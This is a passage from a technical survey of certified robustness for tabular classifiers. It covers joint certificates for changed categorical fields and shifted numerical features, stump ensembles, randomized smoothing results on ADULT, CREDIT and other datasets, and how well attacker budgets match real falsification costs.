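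Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ0)(1 − Δ1),

and the prediction holds if p > 0.5 + Δ.

Suppose each copy of an ADULT record keeps two of the eight categorical fields and has uniform noise with λ = 1 added to its numbers, which are measured in standard deviations. One changed category is visible in a quarter of the copies, so Δ0 = 0.25. A total numerical shift of 0.2, or about 2.4 working hours, gives Δ1 = 0.2/2 = 0.1. Together, these give Δ = 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325, so the vote share must exceed 0.5 + 0.325 = 0.825. Adding the two distances would also be valid, but would require a vote share above 0.85.

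For ablation combined with uniform noise, the formula gives the exact worst case when one number takes the whole shift. Every noisy copy is then either equally likely from both rows or possible from only one, so no certificate that uses only p can do better. Solving for r1 gives the largest shift that the certificate covers alongside a given number of changed categories:

| Changed categories | 1 field visible, p = 0.9 | 1 field visible, p = 1 | 2 fields visible, p = 0.9 | 2 fields visible, p = 1 |
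|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | none | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | none | none |

These radii are for λ = 1 and grow in proportion to λ. Each row of data therefore has a frontier of joint radii instead of a single number, and each extra category allowed to change reduces the numerical shift that can be certified.

The noise on the categories must be independent of the noise on the numbers, but the noise within each group can be dependent. Levine and Feizi's linked cuts can therefore replace uniform noise on the numbers, so the vote can be computed exactly for any deterministic model. With numbers scaled from 0 to 1 in 100 steps and λ = 1, there are 200 possible sets of cuts and 28 pairs of visible fields. Running the model on all 5,600 combinations gives a derandomized joint certificate.

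### A tighter combination when one noise hides the change

The product bound can be loose for other noises. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) gives a recipe that uses the full certificate for one of the two noises. Unlike the adversary in a joint certificate, its adversary controls at most r parts of an object, such as pixels of an image or nodes of a network, and the total change to those same parts is also limited. The smoothing selects each part with a fixed probability, adds noise only to the selected parts, and marks those parts in the model's input. The original and altered objects can produce the same noisy copy only if every altered part is selected.

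The same reasoning applies when ablation covers the categories and another noise covers the numbers:

1. Assume that the winner got all the votes from copies where an altered category was visible. The attack removes these votes, so subtract Δ0 from p.
2. Divide the remainder by 1 − Δ0. This gives the winner's vote share among the copies that hide the change.
3. Use the ordinary certificate for the numerical noise to find how far that share can fall.
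4. Multiply the result by 1 − Δ0. The prediction holds if this is above one half.

These steps reproduce the product formula exactly for uniform noise. They can give a larger radius for Gaussian or Laplace noise because they use the shape of the distribution. The table compares the three types of noise at equal variance, with λ = 1 for the uniform noise, when one category changes and Δ0 = 0.25.

| Vote share p | l1 radius, uniform | l1 radius, Gaussian | l1 radius, Laplace |
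|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

When no category changes, the three radii at p = 0.95 are nearly equal, between 0.90 and 0.95. When one does, Laplace noise gives a clearly larger radius than the others. The winning class then needs two thirds of the votes among the copies that hide the change, because those copies make up only three quarters of the total. The numerical certificate therefore never uses vote shares between one half and two thirds, where Laplace noise performs worst.

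The recipe also works in the other direction, with uniform noise on the numbers and substitution noise on the categories. For two changed five-valued fields with a = 0.4 and a numerical shift of 0.2, the product bound requires a vote share above 0.926. Subtracting the votes that the numerical shift can remove, then running the greedy fill on the categories, lowers this threshold to 0.884.

Scholten and colleagues tested their method on images and citation networks, but not on tables. It gave better trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy than either adding noise to the whole input or plain ablation, especially when the adversary could change only a few parts of the input but could change them a lot. On a table, the method could certify robustness against an adversary who falsifies at most two numbers by a limited total amount.

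### One-hot columns with l1 noise alone

An operator could avoid joint certificates by one-hot encoding the categories and treating every column as a number. One changed category then adds 2 to the l1 distance, so a certificate for one changed category and a numerical shift of 0.2 needs a radius of 2.2. At the same vote share of 0.825, the plain uniform-noise formula needs a λ of about 3.4 to reach this radius. The noise on weekly hours is then up to 41 hours in either direction, compared with 12 in the ablation example. The certificate also covers a 26-hour change in weekly hours, which the operator did not ask for.

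A category change always moves two columns by 1 each. Accounting for this reduces the necessary λ to about 3.0, which is still three times as much noise on every number. The operator can instead keep λ = 1 for the numbers and use wider noise only on the one-hot columns, where matching Δ0 = 0.25 takes a half-width of 3.7.

At that width, a noisy column reveals whether it held a 0 or a 1 in 13% of copies. Ablation shows a field's true value in 25% of copies, however many values the field has. Noise reveals the value of a two-valued field exactly as often, because either column can reveal the answer. For occupation, which has 15 values, the column with the 1 identifies the true value in 13% of copies. In the other copies, the noisy columns rule out about two of the 14 wrong values on average.

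### Stumps with no noise on the categories

For stump ensembles, Horváth and colleagues avoid categorical noise altogether. Their model adds uniform or Gaussian noise to the numbers and reads the true categories. Each categorical feature adds a score that depends only on its own value, so a program can find the most damaging changes directly:

1. Compute the exact distribution of the numerical stumps' total score under noise, with the dynamic programming described earlier.
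2. For each categorical feature, find how far a different value could move the total towards the other class.
3. Add up the r0 largest of these effects and shift the whole distribution by that amount.
4. Read off the new vote share and convert it into a numerical radius with the usual formula.

This procedure is sound because it applies the numerical certificate to the row after the adversary has changed its categories. The greedy choice in step 3 is exact, as in the earlier l0 check for stumps, because the same category changes do the most damage whatever the noisy numbers are.

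The earlier example with weekly hours and education can show the effect. Its three numerical stumps total 0.9, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.3, with probabilities 0.24, 0.40, 0.06, 0.26 and 0.04. Add three categorical features that each score 0.375 for a value typical of low incomes and 0.625 for one typical of high incomes. The model now predicts a high income if all six scores total more than 3. For a row whose three categories all point to a low income:

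| Changed categories | Score from categories | Vote share for low income | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.24 | none |

The numerical stumps alone gave this row a vote share of 0.70 and a radius of 0.4. Adding three categories that agree with the prediction more than doubles the radius, because the numbers then have to move further to outweigh them.

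In their experiments, Horváth and colleagues gave each categorical value one of these two scores, 0.375 or 0.625, depending on the majority class among training rows with that value. Letting the scores vary freely made the model slightly more accurate on unaltered rows but much weaker in the worst case. Scores further from one half would give the categories more influence relative to the numbers.

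### The ADULT and CREDIT results

The main experiment pairs an l0 budget for the categories with an l2 budget for the numbers. The models have one stump per feature and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The figures are balanced certified accuracies in percent, on the last 30% of each dataset's rows. For ADULT:

| Model and changed categories | No numbers | r2 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
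|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | – | 74.9 | 65.7 | 42.4 | 27.4 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| With categories, r0 = 0 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 40.7 | 35.2 |
| With categories, r0 = 1 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 34.3 | 26.6 | 21.8 |
| With categories, r0 = 2 | 33.5 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| With categories, r0 = 3 | 8.9 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

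For CREDIT:

| Model and changed categories | No numbers | r2 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | – | 56.1 | 44.5 | 33.3 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| With categories, r0 = 0 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| With categories, r0 = 1 | 48.2 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 41.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| With categories, r0 = 2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 19.2 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
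| With categories, r0 = 3 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Categorical features help against numerical shifts on both datasets. At an l2 radius of 0.75 on ADULT, certified accuracy is 63.3% with categorical features and 27.4% without them. Horváth and colleagues point out that from this radius on, the model with categorical features has higher certified accuracy even if the adversary also changes two of those features. Numerical features also help against categorical changes. With one categorical feature changed on ADULT, adding numerical features raises certified accuracy from 57.4% to 66.0%.

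But a constant model scores 50% on this measure. With one changed category, the ADULT model beats the constant model only up to a radius of 0.50, and the CREDIT model beats it only when the numbers do not change. The two scores compared at two changed categories and a radius of 0.75, 29.3% and 27.4%, are both far below the constant model's.

The CREDIT split was also favourable. Over five splits, accuracy on unaltered rows averaged 65.3%, compared with 74.1% on that split. With one changed category, accuracy averaged 48.2%, which is lower than the constant model's accuracy.

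### The same test with an l1 budget

An l2 certificate also covers an l1 budget of the same size, so the tables above already give valid l0-and-l1 results. The appendix by Horváth and colleagues tests that pairing directly, with uniform noise of λ = 2. These balanced certified accuracies are averages over five splits:

| Dataset | Model and changed categories | r1 = 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
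| ADULT | Numbers only | 62.1 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| ADULT | With categories, r0 = 0 | 76.9 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| ADULT | With categories, r0 = 1 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| ADULT | With categories, r0 = 2 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| ADULT | With categories, r0 = 3 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| CREDIT | Numbers only | 58.2 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 26.9 |
| CREDIT | With categories, r0 = 0 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
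| CREDIT | With categories, r0 = 1 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| CREDIT | With categories, r0 = 2 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 26.1 | 24.4 |
| CREDIT | With categories, r0 = 3 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

On ADULT, the uniform-noise model's certificate for one changed category and a total shift of 1.5 covers 54.4% of rows on the balanced measure, compared with 20.5% for the Gaussian model over five splits. Uniform noise suits l1 budgets, but this model also uses more noise, with a standard deviation of 1.15, more than four times that of the Gaussian noise.

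So much noise makes the numbers less informative. With numbers only, the uniform model for ADULT is 62.1% accurate on unaltered rows, compared with 74.3% for the Gaussian model. Adding categories raises its accuracy to 76.9%, barely more than the 76.2% from categories alone. Certified accuracy falls slowly as r1 grows partly because the numbers have little influence on the prediction. The less informative numbers lower certified accuracy when categories change, since the numbers are then the main evidence left. With two changed categories and no numerical shift, certified accuracy is 38.3% for the uniform model and 50.7% for the Gaussian model.

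The joint model does worse on ordinary accuracy, classifying 69.8% of ADULT rows correctly, compared with 80.0% for the numbers-only model and about 75% for the constant model.

The appendix covers two more tables. MAMMO, a table about breast biopsies, has only two categorical features and three numerical ones. Allowing one changed category cuts its certified balanced accuracy from 77.0% to 41.0%, and allowing two leaves nothing certified. On BANK, which records whether clients took up a term deposit, the figures for zero, one and two changed categories are 68.3%, 49.1% and 30.9%. A model using only BANK's numerical features reaches 69.5% on unaltered rows, so adding categorical features does not always improve accuracy on such rows.

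Computation is not an obstacle. Training and certifying the numerical part, which accounts for nearly all the running time, took about 20 seconds in total in the l1 experiment on ADULT.

### One threshold for both parts

The stump method relies on scores that add up, so it cannot cover a neural network or a deep tree ensemble. Delattre and colleagues give a joint certificate for any model. Their method applies substitution noise or ablation to the categories and Gaussian noise to the numbers, then computes the exact worst case for a given vote share.

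The worst-case classifier votes for the class on the copies with the highest combined likelihood ratio. For each noisy category, these are the copies whose noisy number is below a cutoff, which is higher for categories more typical of the original row.

Take one changed five-valued field with a = 0.4, and a number that the adversary raises by 0.5σ. The original number is 0. The following classifier leaves the altered row with exactly half the votes:

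| Noisy category | Votes for the class if the number is below | Votes at the original row | Votes at the altered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| original value | 3.01σ | 0.399 | 0.149 |
| one of the three others | 1.05σ | 0.384 | 0.319 |
| altered value | −0.91σ | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| total | | 0.811 | 0.500 |

The joint certificate therefore requires a vote share above 0.811. Separate certificates would require 0.75 for the category and 0.691 for the number, so a row with a share of 0.78 would pass both tests but would not be safe from the combined attack. The product bound is valid but requires a share above 0.898.

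All three cutoffs come from a single threshold t on the combined ratio. Let Φ be the normal cumulative distribution function, r the numerical shift and ρ(z) the ratio of the noisy category z's probability under the original row to its probability under the altered one. The votes at the original row are then

F(t) = sum over z of P(z) × Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)·(ln t + ln ρ(z)) ).

The formula for the altered row replaces P with Q and subtracts r/σ inside Φ.

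With categories alone, many noisy copies have the same ratio. The greedy fill usually has to stop partway through such a group, so no threshold on the ratio matches the required vote share. Gaussian noise breaks these ties, because copies with the same category but different noisy numbers have different ratios. F(t) then rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so exactly one threshold matches any vote share. Ties complicate the calculation but do not invalidate a certificate. Uniform noise leaves many ties, and the subtract-and-rescale recipe still handles it.

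The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model on noisy copies of the row and compute a lower bound on the vote share.
2. List the category changes within the budget. If every field has the same number of values, one representative change is enough.
3. For each change, find the threshold t by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer.
4. Compute the vote share at the altered row.
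5. Take the lowest result and certify the row if it is above one half.

Delattre and colleagues prove that a larger numerical shift never raises the worst share, so testing the largest allowed shift covers all smaller ones. A second bisection finds the largest certified radius. Both searches keep the endpoint that gives the smaller radius, so stopping early cannot produce a false certificate. For ADULT, whose fields differ in size, the program must check 28 pairs of fields when r0 = 2.

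If the noise hides categories instead of replacing them, the threshold has a closed form, and the result agrees with the method of Scholten and colleagues. The final test is correct in the paper's main text, but the appendix prints it with the inequality reversed.

### The hybrid certificate on ADULT

Delattre and colleagues describe their ADULT experiment as a sanity check. They smoothed a linear support vector machine, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features. They then certified it against up to two changed categories combined with an l2 shift of the standardized numbers. Certified accuracy was above 30% at an l2 radius of 1.9 when no categories changed, but with two changed categories they could certify nothing beyond a radius of 0.75.

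The stumps of Horváth and colleagues show the opposite strengths, also measured by ordinary certified accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 19.1% at a radius of 1.5 with no changed categories, but with two it was still 19.4% at a radius of 0.75 and 5.7% at 1.5. The comparison is rough because the models and noise levels differ, but a method that uses the true categories and computes their exact effect has an obvious advantage when categories change.

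A linear model is also an easy test case, because its joint certificate can be computed without smoothing. The model's score is a sum, so the worst set of category changes is again the r0 changes that do the most damage individually. A numerical shift can change the score by at most the l1 budget times the largest weight, or the l2 budget times the length of the weight vector. The hybrid certificate is more useful for models with interactions between features, but the ADULT experiment does not test such a model.

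Network traffic is a more demanding application. In *CertTA* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues certify traffic classifiers against an attacker who pads or delays packets, which shifts numbers, and also inserts dummy packets, which is a discrete change. They tested six models on two datasets against three categories of combined attack, and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. Delattre and colleagues call the method ad hoc, since its certificate relies on noise designed for this one kind of data. Inserting packets also changes the length of the record, whereas a row of ADULT always has 14 fields.

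## How fast does certified accuracy fall as the budget grows, and why?

Certified accuracy falls from one budget to the next by the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and certifies at the first budget but not at the second. It can never rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Delattre and colleagues use this argument to show that their joint certificates cannot grow as more categories are allowed to change.

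### Ten rows at two noise levels

This example uses ten invented rows whose fields each have five possible values. Mild substitution noise (a = 0.8) gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.969, 0.998, 0.99988 and 0.99997 for zero to four changes. Heavy noise (a = 0.4) gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.750, 0.850, 0.884 and 0.913. The table shows the vote share of the correct class and the resulting radius.

| Row | Vote share, mild noise | Radius | Vote share, heavy noise | Radius |
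|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 2 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 2 | 0.92 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.46 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.35 | wrong |

Counting the rows at or above each radius gives two curves:

| Certified accuracy at r0 = | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
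|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Heavy noise | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The curves cross between one and two changes. Heavy noise lowers every vote share in the first eight rows and causes row 9 to be misclassified, so the heavy-noise curve starts lower. But the vote-share thresholds are also much lower under heavy noise, so row 3's radius rises from 1 to 3 even though its vote share falls from 0.995 to 0.89.

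Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where milder noise certified more images at small radii and fewer at large ones. Their best certified accuracy was 53.8% for one changed colour value, 39.4% for two and 17.6% for seven. These figures use the best noise level for each radius, so they don't all come from a single model.

The same caution applies to Hammoudeh and Lowd's partitions on the Weather dataset. The best number of submodels there also depends on the budget, but an operator who deploys one model gets that model's certified accuracy at every budget.

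### Thresholds and vote shares on a real table

Two of the Weather models, an ablation model that sees 20 of the 128 features and the partition with 21 submodels, show how the threshold shapes a published curve. Each threshold follows from the formulas for that method.

| Changed features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, vote share required | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.789 | 0.902 | 0.998 | none |
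| Ablation, certified accuracy | 65.9% | 56.7% | 44.2% | 26.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Partition, votes required out of 21 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Partition, certified accuracy | 76.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 41.5% |

Certified accuracy falls by more with each further change, from 9 points for the first to 22 for the fourth, even though the ablation threshold rises by less each time (0.156 for the first change and 0.096 for the fourth). This is because only 9% of the test rows have a correct prediction with a vote share between 0.5 and 0.656, where the first change raises the threshold, while 22% have one between 0.902 and 0.998, where the fourth does. A model with many high vote shares can therefore keep most of its accuracy at small budgets and lose it suddenly near the largest budget that can be certified.

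The partition's threshold rises by one vote per change. Its certified accuracy falls almost linearly, by 5 to 10 points for each of the first ten changes.

For numerical noise, rearranging the earlier radius formulas gives the vote share required at an l1 radius of r:

- 0.5 + r/(2λ) for uniform noise,
- Φ(r/σ) for Gaussian noise,
- 1 − e^(−r/b)/2 for Laplace noise.

As the budget grows, the uniform threshold rises at a constant rate until it reaches 1. The Gaussian threshold rises steeply and then flattens, reaching 0.841 at one standard deviation, 0.977 at two and 0.999 at three. The Laplace threshold flattens more slowly, reaching 0.816, 0.932 and 0.975 at one, two and three times b. Under Gaussian and Laplace noise, rows with close votes lose their certificates at much smaller budgets than rows with nearly unanimous votes.

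### Where a curve drops to zero

Some certified accuracy curves fall to zero because the proof has a maximum radius, as it does for partitions, ablation and uniform noise. When the data has few columns, partitions and ablation reach their maximum radius after only a few changes.

Horváth and colleagues use uniform noise with λ = 0.35 for their unboosted stumps on DIABETES. This noise can't certify a radius larger than λ, so certified accuracy has to be zero at a radius of 0.50. But accuracy already falls sharply below that limit. Averaged over five splits, certified accuracy was 73.7% without an attack, 58.3% at a radius of 0.10 and 30.1% at 0.25. On BREASTCANCER, which has the same 0-to-1 scaling, it was still 92.1% at 0.25 and 87.1% at 0.50. The stumps on BREASTCANCER tolerate much wider noise, with λ = 2, and start from a higher accuracy of 95.2%.

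A model can reach the cap without becoming fragile. One of Horváth and colleagues' stump ensembles returned the same class for every noisy image, yet with λ = 1 the formula certified it only up to a radius of 1.0.

Estimating the votes by sampling also limits what can be certified. The table gives certified accuracies from Horváth and colleagues' comparison of sampled and exact votes on the handwritten digits 1 and 5, with σ = 0.5 for l2 and λ = 4 for l1.

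| Votes | l2 radius 1.0 | l2 radius 1.5 | l2 radius 2.0 | l1 radius 3.0 | l1 radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 86.9% | 75.0% | 0% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| 100,000 | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0% | 82.9% | 74.6% |
| exact | 87.5% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 83.1% | 75.1% |

With 100,000 samples, certified accuracy under Gaussian noise falls from 78.1% to zero between radii of 1.5 and 2.0. Sampling causes most of that fall, since the exact vote certifies 65.3% of the images at 2.0. With Laplace noise, sampling also caps the certified radius, at about 8.9b for 100,000 samples. With uniform noise, sampling lowers certified accuracy by only half a point at a radius of 3.5. It matters only very close to λ, where a certificate requires an almost unanimous vote. At a radius of exactly 4, the exact vote certifies 39.1% of the images, but no finite sample can certify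 any.

Floating-point precision can also limit the radius that exact votes certify. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on these digits was 82.8% at an l2 radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0 (8σ). Certifying a radius of 2.0 requires a vote share within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. Ordinary floating-point numbers can barely distinguish such a share from 1, so rounding probably caused the drop.

### How much of the fall comes from the proof

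A certified curve can also fall faster than the model's true robustness. Lee and colleagues found the first two points of the true curve by exhaustive search on black-and-white MNIST digits.

| Changed pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust by exhaustive search | 95.4% | 92.6% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Certified | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 9.7% |

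When the budget rose from one change to two, true robustness fell by 2.8 points and certified accuracy fell by 14.7. About 12 of those 14.7 points were therefore lost because the certificate failed to cover images that were in fact robust. It covered 97% of the images that were robust to one change but only 84% of those robust to two. It probably misses a larger share at higher budgets, but checking this would take far more computation, because an image has about 308,000 altered versions within two changes and 80 million with exactly three.

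The certified curve also has an odd step, falling by only 1.5 points between three and four changes. For yes-or-no features and a = 0.8, the tight bound requires vote shares of 0.875, 0.969, 0.992 and 0.993 for one to four changes, then 0.997 for five. The third and fourth thresholds are almost equal, so few images can have a vote share between them. A noise level near 0.8 would therefore explain the step, even if the digits are not unusually resistant to a fourth change.

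An exhaustive search is more practical for the categorical fields of ADULT. Changing up to two categories gives 3,390 altered versions of the clerk's record. If ablation leaves two of the eight categorical fields visible, 28 classifier runs, one for each pair of fields, give the exact vote for each version. Checking every version takes about 95,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 100,000 samples usually used for a single certificate.

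### A sweep in which more noise helps

Horváth and colleagues found an exception to the usual trade-off between accuracy and radius when they varied the width of uniform noise for stumps on the digits 1 and 5. Certified accuracies at each l1 radius were:

| λ | Radius 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 92.1% | 62.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
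| 4 | 96.6% | 94.1% | 89.9% | 39.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 87.4% | 75.1% | 60.7% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 90.4% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 80.3% | 72.9% | 67.4% | 61.9% | 49.6% |

Up to λ = 8, widening the noise never lowers certified accuracy at radii of 1 or more, and accuracy without an attack is slightly higher at λ = 8 than at λ = 1. The main text gives 87.3% for a radius of 4.0, 0.1 points below the appendix's figure. The usual trade-off returns at λ = 16, where accuracy without an attack falls to 90.4% and the certified accuracy curve crosses the one for λ = 8 between radii of 6 and 7.

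This happens because training placed the thresholds outside the range of the data. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but when the researchers trained stumps on the digits 2 and 6 with λ = 2, every split was below −1 or above 1.9. Only a pixel with added noise can cross such a threshold. With λ = 2, a black pixel's noisy value lies between −2 and 2, and a white pixel's between −1 and 3. A black pixel therefore never produces a value above 2, while a white pixel does in a quarter of noisy copies.

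Such evidence becomes rarer as the noise widens. With λ = 8, a white pixel exceeds every possible value of a black one in only 1 in 16 noisy copies. But an ensemble of hundreds of stumps can find this evidence in many pixels, so the vote remains accurate.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any noisy value could have come from a black or a white pixel. For the digits 1 and 5, the average certified l2 radius rose from 1.74 at σ = 0.25 to 2.16 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 1.88 at σ = 4.

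An l1 radius of 4.0 is fairly small for an image with 784 pixels. It lets an adversary turn four pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by about 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in brightness. In a table with six numerical features on the same scale, two rows within the recorded range can be at most 6 apart in l1 distance. If two rows have different predictions and each has a certificate at radius r, they must be more than 2r apart, for the same reason as with l0 budgets, so certificates of radius 3 or more could cover rows of only one predicted class. With so few features, wide noise also leaves many copies with no useful evidence. The results of this sweep may therefore not carry over to small tables.

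### The constant-predictor test

A model that always predicts the same class keeps its accuracy at every budget, so it is the natural baseline for a certified accuracy curve. On a two-class task, its balanced accuracy is 50%, and its plain accuracy is at least 50% if it predicts the larger class. At budgets where a model's certified curve is below this baseline, the model has fewer provably correct predictions than the constant model.

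A high average certified radius can hide low accuracy. For the digits 2 and 6 with λ = 16, Horváth and colleagues' constant ensemble had an average radius of 8.30 but was 51.9% accurate, while stumps trained on randomly drawn noisy copies had an average radius of 6.65 and were 96.4% accurate. With Gaussian noise of σ = 4, the constant ensemble had an average radius of 12.17, while the best-trained stumps had an average radius of 1.65 and were 95.1% accurate.

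The next table shows the results of applying the test to the joint certificates, using balanced accuracy averaged over five splits. Each entry is the largest tested numerical radius at which the model scores above 50%. "None" means that the model doesn't score above 50% even when the numbers stay the same. Tests stopped at a radius of 1.50.

| Dataset | l1, no category changed | l1, one changed | l2, no category changed | l2, one changed |
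|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 1.50 | none | 1.25 | none |
| MAMMO | 1.50 | none | 0.75 | none |
| BANK | 1.50 | none | 0.50 | 0 |

When no category changes, every model passes at some numerical radius. Most models fail once one category changes, and only ADULT passes with both a changed category and a numerical shift. CREDIT's l2 result is uncertain because its score at a radius of 1.25 is 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. With two changed categories, only ADULT's l2 model passes, at 50.7% with no numerical shift.

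The models compare less well with a constant model on plain accuracy than on balanced accuracy. On ADULT, a constant model scores 75%, and the joint l1 model is below that even without an attack. The model that uses only numerical features is above it at an l1 radius of 0.25 (77.3%) but below it at 0.50 (73.3%). On CREDIT, a constant model scores about 70%, and none of the models beats it on average at any budget. Balanced accuracy is the better measure if the smaller class matters as much as the larger one, as it often does in fraud detection, where a constant model would either miss every fraud or flag every payment.

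Certified accuracy falls more slowly on some tables. On MUSHROOM, balanced certified accuracy is 70.7% with three changed features. On Weather, the partition with 21 submodels stays above the constant model's 21.9% for up to seven changes, and the ablation model with 20 visible features does so for up to three.

Horváth and colleagues also tested SPAMBASE, which has 57 numerical features that describe e-mails. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 80.6% for l1 perturbations and 40.9% for l2 perturbations. The l2 result is worse than always predicting the more common of the two classes, which would be right at least half the time.

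### Published results side by side

The table lists tabular-data results for the two feature-hiding methods and the stump methods. An asterisk marks balanced accuracy. "Range" means each feature runs from 0 to 1, and "SD" means the radius is in standard deviations. BREASTCANCER's constant-model figure is for the same split as its other results.

| Method | Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Constant model |
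|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, 21 tree submodels | Weather | r0 = 4 | 76.1% | 50.0% | 21.9% |
| Ablation, 6 features visible | Weather | r0 = 4 | 47.2% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Partition, 21 tree submodels | Ames | r0 = 3 | 65.5% | 50.2% | 31.4% |
| Stumps, exact l0 check | MUSHROOM | r0 = 3 | 90.4%* | 70.7%* | 50%* |
| Stumps trained for l1, no smoothing | BREASTCANCER | r1 = 1.0, range | 98.5% | 64.2% | about 74% |
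| Smoothed stumps, boosted | BREASTCANCER | r1 = 1.0, range | 100.0% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Smoothed stumps, boosted | DIABETES | r1 = 0.05, range | 77.9% | 72.1% | at least 50% |
| Smoothed stumps | SPAMBASE | r1 = 1.0, SD | 89.1% | 80.6% | at least 50% |
| Smoothed stumps, joint | ADULT | r0 = 1 and r1 = 1.5, SD | 76.9%* | 54.4%* | 50%* |
| Smoothed stumps, joint | CREDIT | r0 = 1 and r1 = 1.5, SD | 65.1%* | 42.2%* | 50%* |

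Only rows with the same dataset, budget and accuracy measure allow a direct comparison of methods, and even the two Weather results use different base models. Across datasets, a higher percentage may only reflect an easier task or a smaller budget. The l1 radius of 1.0 lets one feature move across its whole observed range on BREASTCANCER, but by one standard deviation on SPAMBASE. The Ames radius probably counts encoded columns, so it may cover fewer than three changed fields.

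## Do these budgets match what an attacker of a tabular system can do?

An l0 budget treats every field as equally easy to change, and an l1 budget treats every unit of change in any number as equally easy. Real attackers face different limits: lenders read some fields from official documents, some fields change together, some values are not allowed, and some fields are harder to falsify than others. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) lists self-reported income, repayment amounts, merchant categories and device data among the fields that an attacker of a credit model can often alter, and date of birth and account age among those the attacker cannot.

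Kireev and colleagues estimated prices for false values in two fraud tables, partly from online shops and darknet markets:

| False value | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Different device type | $0.10 |
| Yahoo email address | $0.12 |
| Address in another postcode | $1 |
| Payslip with a different income | $10 |
| Stolen Visa or Mastercard | $20 |
| Earthlink email address | $50 |
| Address at a closed email provider | impossible |

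An l0 budget counts each of these as one change.

### Attacks inside and outside the budget

A certificate covers a real attacker if every row the attacker can produce lies within the certified budget. The certificate is then valid but may be pessimistic, because it must also hold for rows that nobody can produce. For example, 94 rows differ from the clerk's in one categorical field. If the lender checks race, sex and native country against documents, the clerk can produce only 48 of them. With two changes allowed, he can produce 927 of the 3,390. If any of the rows he can't produce changes the prediction, his row gets no certificate, even if none of the rows he can produce would change it.

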